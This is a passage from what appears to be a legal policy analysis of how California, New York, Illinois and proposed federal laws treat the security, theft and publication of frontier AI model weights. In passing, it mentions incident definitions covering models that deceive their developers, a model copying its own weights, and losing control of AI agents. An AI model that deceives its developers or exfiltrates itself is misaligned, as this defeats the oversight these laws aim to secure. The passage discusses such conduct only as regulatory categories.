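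Newsom released the resulting recommendations on 18 November 2026 under the heading "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would mandate independent oversight, establish enforceable safety standards and authorise emergency shutdowns of dangerous models, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). None of these headline proposals is a ban on publishing weights. The enforceable standards could, however, set California's first minimum level of security for unreleased weights, if legislators chose to cover them.

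The shutdown proposal matters more for open-weight developers. The September order did not limit the "kill switch" to models the developer controls. A duty without that limit would revive the objection that nobody can switch off copies on other people's computers. The recommendations have no legal force until legislators act on them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027.

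## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

Neither New York's RAISE (Responsible AI Safety and Education) Act nor Illinois's SB 315, in its final form, stops a developer from publishing a model's weights. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, much as SB 1047 would have done in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes with legislators. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's SB 53. Illinois enacted SB 315, a similar law, in July 2026. It takes effect on the same day and also requires annual independent audits.

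### What New York's legislature passed in June 2025

The first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), regulated "large developers", meaning companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. A frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing power to train. The bill also covered models that cost more than $5 million in computing power to train through knowledge distillation, which uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one of similar ability.

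A large developer had to write a safety and security protocol and publish a redacted copy. The protocol had to describe cybersecurity protections for frontier models "within the large developer's control". That phrase had much the same effect as "unreleased" in SB 53.

The bill's list of reportable safety incidents included both the "inadvertent release" and the "escape" of model weights. Like SB 1047, it also included theft, misappropriation, malicious use and unauthorised access. An event counted even if nobody was hurt, as long as it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The developer had 72 hours to report an incident to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The theft of a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon would very likely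 have qualified, but an accidental upload that the developer reversed before anyone downloaded the files might not have.

Under the RAISE Act, as under SB 1047, a planned publication of weights was not an incident, but the developer might have had to report what other people later did with them. SB 1047 required reports about derivatives only if the developer controlled them, and the RAISE Act had no such limit. If a developer learned that a criminal group was using a downloaded copy to plan a deadly attack, it would probably have had to report this as malicious use. It did not have to look for such cases, since the 72-hour reporting period began only when it learned of the incident or of facts that gave it good reason to believe one had occurred.

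### The ban on unreasonably risky releases

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer also had to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". It could not deploy the model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Publishing weights counted as deployment, because deploying included making a model "foreseeably available" to others for modification or copying.

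The ban applied to both hosted and open-weight models, but as with SB 1047, it would have been harder for open-weight developers to satisfy because they cannot intervene after release. The same model could therefore have been lawful to offer through an API but unlawful to offer as a download. The bill also required developers to consider this difference by testing whether a model could "be modified" in a way that would increase the risk of critical harm.

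SB 53 has no such ban. Gluck's analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, listed the ban first among the differences between the two bills, under the heading "strict liability". That heading is misleading because strict liability applies however careful somebody has been, whereas under the New York bill a developer's precautions would have helped determine whether a risk was unreasonable.

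The ban had limits that matter for open-weight models. As under SB 1047, developers judged the risk themselves and did not need approval before release. Critical harm also had to result from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or a model committing a serious crime with "no meaningful human intervention". Damage done by human hackers directing a published model would apparently have fallen outside the definition, even if it reached a billion dollars.

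When a person misused a model, the bill attributed the harm to the developer only if three conditions were all met. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm. The person's conduct had to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities. And the developer had to have been able to prevent or reduce the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols. The second condition would have helped open-weight developers most, because anyone who publishes a powerful model can foresee that some user might misuse it, but a mass-casualty attack is rarely a probable result. The third could have worked against them, because the attorney general could argue that keeping the weights on the company's servers was a security measure that would have prevented the harm.

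Legislators narrowed this test shortly before passing the bill. The draft of 3 June, also published by the New York State Senate, held a developer responsible if its activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" for somebody to inflict the harm. Publishing a capable model's weights makes many things easier, including harmful ones, so that wording would have been considerably stricter on open release. The narrower test appeared in the draft of 9 June, and both houses passed the bill three days later, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*, a legislative tracker.

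The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as well as a court order. An order could have stopped a planned publication but could not have recalled weights that people had already downloaded.

### The version that takes effect in January 2027

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 but attached a memorandum objecting that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm DWT, quotes the memorandum and reports that she had already agreed changes with the legislature. She signed the amending act on 27 March 2026.

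The June version was due to take effect 90 days after it became law. By the tracker's dates, that was 19 March, eight days before Hochul signed its replacement. New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases therefore seems to have been in force for about a week, though it probably had no practical effect.

The amending act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the whole of the June text and put a new one in its place. Several provisions disappeared:

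- the ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- the duty to put safeguards in place before deployment
- the duty to report thefts, accidental releases and escapes of weights that have not hurt anyone
- the special rule for distilled models
- the duty to record tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them

Most of the new text comes from California's law, including the thresholds, the definition of deploying and the duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports. As in California, a large developer's framework must cover "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights". The definition of a critical safety incident also comes from California's law, including the condition that somebody is hurt.

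The best-known remaining difference from California's law is the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. The time runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The shorter deadline is of limited help with stolen weights, because a theft becomes an incident only once somebody is hurt. New York will hear about the injury sooner than California, but not necessarily about the theft.

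New York also requires a framework that "describes in detail" how a developer "handles" each subject, while California only requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. According to Gluck's updated comparison, the difference between those verbs may have no practical effect. The words "in detail" seem more useful, because they give the attorney general some basis for objecting to a framework that covers weight security in a single sentence.

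Developers will report to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, according to DWT. The office can make rules, while its Californian counterpart has no general power to do so. The companion bill in the state Assembly, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lets the office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. The office might use this power to require developers to report thefts of weights that have not injured anyone, although a developer could object that such a rule contradicts the law's definition of an incident. A rule against publishing weights would be much harder to justify, since the law no longer restricts releases.

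A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It contains nothing about the model's risks for the office to assess, so the requirement is not a form of pre-release approval. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day. Only large frontier developers have to file, so somebody who runs downloaded weights should not be fined, even though the penalty clause refers to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term the law does not define.

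The final law lowered the maximum fines for other violations to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. These fines apply to large developers that fail to report an incident, publish a required document or follow their own frameworks. The June version's penalty section provided for court orders, but the final version's does not. The final law also lacks California's whistleblower protections. Federal legislation could still override the New York, California and Illinois laws.

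### The AI Alliance's campaign

While the June version awaited Hochul's decision, the AI Alliance campaigned against it. In *Don’t let the RAISE Act drive New York’s innovators, researchers, and businesses*, it predicted that the bill would impose "steep liability" on large developers if other people used or modified their open models to cause harm. It argued that this would encourage "large developers to stop releasing open AI models", leaving the start-ups and researchers who depend on those models with only a few proprietary ones to choose from.

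This objection had some merit against the June version. The ban required a developer to consider what strangers might do with its weights, and "unreasonable" is a vague standard to rely on when deciding whether to release an expensive model. A company that gives its weights away also has less to gain from taking a legal risk than one that charges for access. The AI Alliance was also right that the bill's reporting duty could extend to events far downstream of the developer.

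But it overstated how the liability worked. The violation was releasing a model when the risk was already unreasonable, so the attorney general could not have fined a developer simply because somebody misused its model. A developer that had tested carefully and found no dangerous abilities would have had a good defence. The ban concerned only critical harm, so developers did not have to prevent "every potential misuse", contrary to what the campaign suggested. The largest fine for a first violation was $10 million, less than a tenth of what a frontier model had to cost in computing power before the bill covered it.

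Some of the campaign's other claims were wrong or only half right. It warned that the bill would regulate developers who spent more than $5 million on computing power for a frontier model. That figure applied only to distilled models, and the bill imposed duties only on companies that had spent over $100 million in total on frontier models. The campaign also claimed that the bill had no exception for research and development or internal use. Internal use did count as deployment, but training, developing and evaluating a model did not. The campaign described foreign developers as out of scope, but the bill covered any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, wherever the company was based. Companies that spent less than the threshold would have been exempt, whether foreign or American.

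The bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, defended it as a modest measure aimed at a handful of companies. Gounardes's press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), described the law as requiring "basic safety and security protocols" from the largest developers while supporting innovation, and celebrated a win over "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". The bill's narrow scope is a good answer to start-ups and researchers who worried about having duties of their own, since they would have had none. It is a weaker answer to the claim that they would suffer indirectly, because if a large developer stopped publishing weights, small companies would lose access to them too.

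The June version gave developers a reason to withhold the weights of a model that could plausibly help cause mass casualties, which was arguably the purpose of the ban. For the great majority of models, that version would have meant testing, paperwork and some legal uncertainty.

Most of the campaign's case does not apply to the version that takes effect in 2027, which drops the ban, the "unreasonable risk" standard, the rule on distilled models and the fines of up to $30 million. An open-weight developer must publish the same documents as a company that hosts its model, and it faces no penalty for releasing a risky model if those documents are honest and it has followed its own framework. It may still have to report a catastrophe caused by a downloaded copy, a much smaller burden than being held responsible for it, because the law covers incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier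 models".

### Illinois: weight security through the developer's own framework

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, had presented it in similar terms to the New York bill, saying, "This bill is not about stopping innovation" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*). DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law "closely tracks" those of California and New York. SB 315 does not ban releasing risky models.

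The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats the Californian item on weights. A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", which covers both tampering and theft. The developer must describe its own safeguards, put them into practice and comply with them, but the law doesn't impose the safeguards directly. A developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can be fined up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation.

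Like SB 53, the law sets no minimum security standard, and a successful theft of weights is not in itself an offence by the developer. If a company's framework promises that two senior engineers must approve every transfer of weights, and a thief succeeds because the company had quietly dropped this check, the company has broken the law. If the framework promised only ordinary password protection and the company provided it, the same theft would not show a violation, however poor the protection was.

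Illinois's framework duty begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. During 2027, Illinois will require incident reports and transparency reports but no account of how developers protect their weights. Large developers that operate in New York or California will have to publish one anyway. As in New York, developers must report incidents within 72 hours. They must notify both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The condition that somebody is hurt also applies in Illinois.

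Illinois's SB 315 slightly changes the definition of deployment, which helps developers that want to share weights with a limited group. California and New York don't count making a model available to a third party as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, and Illinois adds "researching" to those purposes. A company could therefore give the weights to a university laboratory for study without first publishing a transparency report. SB 315 also reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so a city such as Chicago could not add its own rule against publishing weights.

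### The audits from 2028

From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent third party each year to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and public statements. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the duty applies. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois is the first state with such a requirement.

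California's legislators removed third-party audits from SB 53 before Illinois adopted them. New York's draft of 3 June 2025 would have made developers "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit", but legislators had dropped that requirement by 9 June. The Illinois law uses the same words. Its audit requirement is delayed until 2028, which gives the field about a year and a half to build up the necessary expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

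The audits should give the item on weights more force than it has in California or New York, where the law doesn't require regular outside checks. Since a developer must comply with its framework, an auditor must check whether the promised protections exist and work as described. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail and explain any material deviation from the law. But the audit mainly tests compliance, so an auditor could find a company fully compliant if it follows a weak plan for protecting its weights.

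A company must give its auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law. The list does not mention weights. An auditor probably would not need a copy, because access logs, system settings and staff interviews would usually be better evidence of how well a company guards its weights than the weights themselves. If an auditor did need to examine the weights, the company could keep them on its premises. The law allows it to require confidentiality and to restrict "note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety.

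These restrictions address a real danger, since an auditor who left with a detailed description of a company's defences would become a target for thieves. They could also make an audit less thorough, because an auditor who is not allowed to take notes or keep copies will find it harder to support a critical finding that the company disputes. The law does not specify who decides whether a restriction goes too far, but it requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which may limit which restrictions they can accept. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result.

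Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact it on the same grounds. If they obtain an unredacted version or the auditor's working papers, the state's freedom of information law does not require them to release these documents. The public may therefore learn that a company broke its promises about protecting weights without learning which protection failed.

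## The federal FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would replace much of the three state laws with a national standard. Developers could still publish a model's weights, as long as they issued a report on the model by the time they released it. They would have to report any theft of weights within 72 hours, even if nobody was injured. The bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce emergency power to suspend or restrict a dangerous model, which could temporarily stop a developer from publishing the model's weights.

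Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. It grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The two had circulated that proposal in June as a discussion draft to collect comments. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to back a bill that overrode state AI laws, and Trahan joined him because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. In September, H.R. 9925 was pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

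The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as introduced, defines a frontier model by the same threshold of 10^26 training operations as the state laws. Every company that has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and must report incidents and publish a report on each model it releases. A large frontier developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years, must also publish a frontier AI framework and hire an auditor every year. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion, must also retain an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private assessor.

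### Securing "nonpublic model weights"

A large developer's framework would have to cover "Cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". As in California, the developer would have to publish the framework and follow it.

"Nonpublic" limits this duty much as "unreleased" does in the state laws, but it is slightly clearer, because weights shared with a few partners under contract are plainly not public. The bill also omits California's phrase "by internal or external parties", which avoids the question of whether a model that copies its own weights counts as a "party".

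The bigger difference from the state laws is that developers might not be free to choose their own level of protection. The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must issue "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" within 180 days of enactment. They must cover every subject on the list, including weights. It is unclear whether the Under Secretary could require particular safeguards, such as encryption, or could only specify what a framework must discuss. If the Under Secretary could require safeguards, the bill would impose a stronger duty to secure weights than any of the three states does. Either way, the item on the list concerns nonpublic weights, so it would be a poor basis for a rule against publishing weights.

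The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also provided for a "Report on model weight, data center, and open source security". The sponsors carried only part of the draft into H.R. 9925 and left this report out. The Under Secretary would have to write the minimum requirements without it, unless Congress ordered the report in another bill.

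### Reporting a theft before it hurts anyone

For frontier models, the first kind of critical safety incident the bill lists is "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights". California's definition uses nearly the same words but, unlike the federal one, requires that the event result in death or bodily injury.

This item is identical in the June draft, although the sponsors rewrote much of the definition around it. They dropped a vague item about the failure of a model's "risk-mitigation measures" and added items on harm from a catastrophic risk and on models that deceive their developers. The deception item closely resembles California's. The sponsors had evidently read California's text, so they probably left out California's injury condition on purpose.

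A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has occurred. If a company discovered on Monday morning that somebody had copied its weights to an unknown server, it would have to tell the Under Secretary by Thursday morning. Under the state laws, it could wait until it learned of an injury. Like California's law, the bill sets a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the bill's deadline would cover a theft that poses such a risk even if it has not yet harmed anyone.

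The definition has the same drawback as California's July 2025 wording. It omits SB 1047's condition that the event increase the risk of critical harm, so it also covers trivial cases of unauthorised access. The Under Secretary would have to review every report of such cases that developers submitted.

A planned publication of weights is not an incident, because the developer has authorised it. It is less clear whether later changes to the published weights by strangers would count, since "unauthorized modification" might include fine-tuning that breaks the licence. The sponsors seem to have been thinking mainly of theft. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes this kind of incident as unauthorised access or exfiltration, without mentioning modification.

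### Publication as a "substantial modification"

As in California, deploying a model means making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers an open-weight release.

The FRONTIER Act also lists "releasing a model weight of" a model as an example of a "substantial modification", which it defines as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that "necessitates for such model an assessment of catastrophic risk". The other examples are adding a feature and enabling a new way to fine-tune the model. The June draft used the same words.

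These definitions help determine when a developer must publish a transparency report. It must do so before, or at the same time as, deploying a model that is new or includes a substantial modification. Suppose a company launches a hosted model in March and publishes a first report, then decides in September to post the weights for download. The company has to publish a second report because it is changing how it deploys the model, even though the model itself is the same. That report must give the release date, describe the modification and state any general restrictions, such as licence terms. It must also set out each assessment of catastrophic risk that the company carried out under its framework, with the results. The company can then publish the weights immediately. If it had offered the weights from the start, it would have needed only the first report, which was required because the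 model was new.

The bill therefore treats publishing weights as a lawful act that calls for a new assessment of the risks. The March assessment might have relied on the company's ability to monitor users and close accounts, and neither safeguard applies to a downloaded copy. But as in California, the report needs no approval, and a worrying result does not in itself make the release unlawful. The developer still decides whether to deploy a model, though its framework must explain how it uses such results to make that decision.

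Two gaps could weaken the duty. First, a developer might argue that releasing the weights of a fairly harmless model does not "necessitate" an assessment and so is not a substantial modification. The Under Secretary would have to settle such questions in regulations within 180 days of enactment. Second, the report covers only assessments made under a frontier AI framework, which smaller frontier developers do not need. A start-up could apparently publish a frontier model's weights with a report that contained no risk assessment.

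An open-weight developer may also disagree with officials about what counts as a risk. For weapons, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers only assistance "that is not publicly available". A developer could argue that its model adds nothing if people can already get the same help from another open-weight model. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available "from a source other than a foundation model". This suggests that a developer could not justify a risky release by pointing to an earlier one. The export rule of January 2025 took the opposite approach by exempting models no more advanced than the best published one.

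### Penalties and redactions

A developer that broke the rules on frameworks, reports and incidents could be fined up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that reported a theft of weights 30 days late could in theory owe $30 million. Unlike California's fines, these apply to frontier developers of every size. The US attorney general could sue, as could state attorneys general who had signed up to receive incident reports. They could also seek an injunction to enforce the rules, which might delay an open-weight release until the developer had published its report. The bill also prohibits knowingly false statements in a transparency report, so a developer could not legally describe a bad test result as a good one.

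Developers could redact what they publish on the same grounds as in California, and also to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms". Unlike California's law, the FRONTIER Act would require them to give the government an unredacted copy, which would go to the Under Secretary. Officials could read a company's full account of how it protects its weights, while the public might see very little of it.

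This would put detailed descriptions of several companies' defences in one government office, making it an attractive target for anyone planning a theft. The bill requires the Under Secretary to restrict access to incident reports, but that clause does not clearly cover the unredacted frameworks. The weights would stay with the developers, because none of these duties involves sending them to the government.

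### What auditors and verifiers could see

A large developer's annual auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework. The company would have to provide "all materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary", which is broad enough to include weights if the auditor needed them. As in Illinois, the company could impose confidentiality and restrict note-taking and copying. The federal bill would also let the company require that the review take place on its own premises.

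The verification organisations would have a broader task and somewhat stronger rights. They would assess whether a very large developer kept its promises and whether its safeguards were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier could therefore call a weak plan for protecting weights inadequate and recommend changes, even if the company had followed the plan. Under the same test, a verifier might advise a company to keep a model's weights private, but the company would only have to respond to the advice, and the bill sets no penalty for rejecting it.

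Any restrictions a company places on verifiers must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information". Unreleased weights would surely qualify, so a company could refuse to let a copy leave its servers. But the verifier's report must describe any material limit on its access, and the Under Secretary would receive the report at the same time as the company. That should discourage companies from using confidentiality to obstruct an assessment.

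### The emergency power

The Secretary of Commerce could issue an order "suspending or restricting a frontier developer's development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model after finding that the activity presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could issue a provisional order sooner, based on a preliminary determination, but it would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly by making a new finding each time.

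The order could apply to "particular means or channels of access". The Secretary could therefore forbid a company from publishing a model's weights but allow it to keep offering the model through an API. An order could also make a model's use conditional on "specified safeguards or security measures", presumably including better protection of its weights. While such an order lasted, a developer might have to keep a particular model's weights secret.

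The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of disaster. Under a literal reading, the Secretary would need to show that the risk exists now, which is easier than showing that a disaster is close. A developer would answer that this makes "imminent" meaningless. The developer could request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, but could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. A final order would go before a federal court in Washington, D.C., which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

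Developers could still publish weights without anyone's approval, and the Secretary might act too late to stop them. A developer may post its transparency report and the weights at the same time, so the Secretary could learn of a release only after thousands of people had downloaded the files. The Secretary would get some earlier warning about very large developers, because a verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

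An order could do much less once the weights were public. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and their successors, along with anyone who knows of the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them in the restricted activity. The developer would have to take down its download page. A site such as Hugging Face might have to remove the developer's files if it knew about the order and continued to distribute them on the developer's behalf. But someone who had already downloaded the weights and ran them independently would not normally be acting in concert with the developer. The bill has no provision for recalling or deleting such copies.

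Unless the order provides otherwise, it also applies to "any model produced by modification of the weights or parameters" of the restricted model. This covers fine-tuned and merged versions, as well as copies compressed by storing the weights less precisely or removing some of them. The clause does not add to the people whom the order binds. The developer could not avoid the order by relabelling a lightly altered model, but the order would not bind a stranger who fine-tuned a copy unless the stranger was working with the developer.

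The Secretary might also be able to order a large technology company to stop hosting somebody else's frontier model, if the company had trained one of its own. The power covers any frontier developer's use of "a frontier model", and the bill does not require the developer to have trained that model itself. Commerce could therefore stop some of the biggest providers from offering a downloaded model, but it could not use this power against a university or a criminal group that had never trained a frontier model.

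Breaking an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, much heavier than penalties elsewhere in the bill. Wilful violators could also face a criminal fine and up to ten years in prison. This procedure would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not use an export letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June 2026 for that purpose, though it could still restrict exports on other grounds.

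### What would happen to the state laws

The most disputed part of the June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The sponsors narrowed this part during seven weeks of revisions, according to Capitol Releases. The same release quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the revised bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still saw flaws in it.

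H.R. 9925 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The override is narrower than the June version but has no end date. Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although the word "new" could suggest that existing laws are spared.

The FRONTIER Act would probably block several state rules on model weights. Its list of blocked subjects includes state requirements to report "unauthorized access to or exfiltration of model weights" and to give auditors access to weights. The federal reporting requirement would be stronger than the state ones it replaces because it covers thefts that have not injured anyone.

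A state ban on publishing weights does not clearly fall within any of the three areas, and neither does a rule like the one in New York's June 2025 bill, which would have forbidden releases that created an unreasonable risk. States could not require an outside body's certification or approval before a release, because the section on audits covers that. They also could no longer require a company to report the theft of its weights. But they could apparently still prohibit a release directly. The sponsors may not have intended this, and a court might find that such a ban conflicted with the federal scheme. As drafted, though, the bill would not guarantee open-weight developers a single national rule.

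The proposal continued to change after its introduction. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in August one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to take it up in September and add language on containing models, in response to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Trahan then published a new section-by-section summary on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast reports that the proposal would let more protective state laws stand, and mentions no change to the provisions on weights or to the emergency power. The federal rules would then set a minimum, so Illinois could keep any stricter audit rules. Developers in all three states would still have to report thefts of weights to the federal government before anyone was hurt.

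## Federal drafts that would let the government block a release

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could publish a model's weights without permission unless the Secretary of Commerce issued an emergency order. Two stronger proposals appeared in late 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards and let the Secretary of Commerce block a release that seemed too dangerous. Under either proposal, a developer that failed to get clearance could not publish that model's weights, though neither would order developers in general to keep weights secret.

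Neither proposal is law. Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to his press release, carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from three members of the House. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, so even the MONITOR Act will almost certainly have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

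### How an approval rule differs from a secrecy rule

A secrecy rule would forbid developers to disclose model weights, however harmless the model, and require them to guard the weights. Under a pre-release approval rule, officials would instead decide whether a particular model is safe enough to release. If they refused, then just as under a secrecy rule, the developer could not publish the model's weights.

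These drafts would let the government refuse a release because the model is dangerous, so a developer could remove hazardous material from the training data, test the model again and reapply. Approval rules also usually cover hosted models, so a company that failed to get clearance could not sell access through an API either. A rule requiring developers to keep weights secret would still allow API access, since API users never receive the weights.

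An approval rule does not by itself protect weights from theft. Unless the law also requires developers to secure unreleased weights, a developer could keep a blocked model on poorly guarded servers without breaking the rule. This gap matters because the models officials block are the ones they consider most dangerous.

The two kinds of rule could still have similar results for the most capable models. If a regulator asked whether a model would remain safe after other people fine-tuned it, an open-weight developer would have to show either that the model lacked dangerous abilities or that its safeguards would survive the fine-tuning, and the latter is very hard to prove. The same model might therefore be acceptable through an API but not as a download, as under New York's June 2025 bill.

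It also matters whether officials approve a model or a particular way of releasing it. If they approve the model, a company could get clearance for a hosted version and later publish the weights under the same approval. Publishing the weights would need a second decision if the approval covered only the method of release. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, deals with a similar problem by treating the release of weights as a "substantial modification", although this only triggers another report.

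Supporters of approval rules have a good argument that the government's only real chance to prevent access to model weights is before publication, because nobody can recall weights once they are downloaded. The inability to recall them also gives officials a reason to be more cautious about open releases.

### Approval in practice during 2026

The US government was already deciding when some models could be released before Schiff introduced his bill. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Commerce Department's June letter on Anthropic's models was about foreign nationals, but in practice it required the company to withdraw public access to Fable 5. The White House had recently ordered a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test new models' hacking abilities before release. Senior officials had also considered mandatory licensing like that of the Food and Drug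 Administration, which decides whether new medicines can go on sale.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a less formal version of this process. OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone at launch, but at the government's request it first offered the model only to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had disclosed to officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wrote that this formalised the practice of government approval and doubted that OpenAI's cooperation was entirely voluntary.

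A limited preview works for a hosted model because the company can add users gradually and stop if something goes wrong. An open-weight developer could give the weights to a few partners first, but any partner could leak them, and everyone else would still get access at once when the developer published them. If officials came to expect gradual releases, open-weight developers would have difficulty offering them.

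### The MONITOR Act

The MONITOR Act comes closest to a pure approval rule. No developer could release a covered model without approval. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a "full-on licensing regime" that would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. The FRONTIER Act also relies on private assessors of this kind.

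In a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had warned that developers were losing control of AI agents and argued that Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. For these reasons, he wanted a law requiring "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, an idea he called one of the most promising suggestions. An approval rule that covers every release reflects his concern with dangerous models in general.

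Publishing weights makes a model more fully available than any other kind of release, so a licensing system would ordinarily require approval for it. Hashim and colleagues mention no exemption for open-weight developers, no duty to secure weights, and no rule on who is responsible for harm done with an altered copy. Exempting open-weight models would be odd in such a law, because a company could then avoid the licence by publishing the weights of its most dangerous model.

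Modified copies are a harder problem for a licensing system. If every fine-tuned version counted as a new model, thousands of small developers who adapt open-weight models might each need a licence. If none did, somebody could remove an approved model's safeguards and distribute the result under the original approval. Lawmakers can reduce the problem with a computing-power threshold, as California's vetoed SB 1047 did by exempting most fine-tuning from its duties. But removing safeguards can take little computing power, so such a threshold would miss some of the changes that matter most.

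A licensing system also makes releases depend more on the regulator's workload. OpenAI's plan, by contrast, would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, to evaluate models before release, but CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the office missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) concluded that this requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Under OpenAI's plan, developers could release models untested if the office were understaffed. If the law required approval, the same shortage would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones, unless the law treated a lack of response as approval.

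### The SAFE AI Act draft

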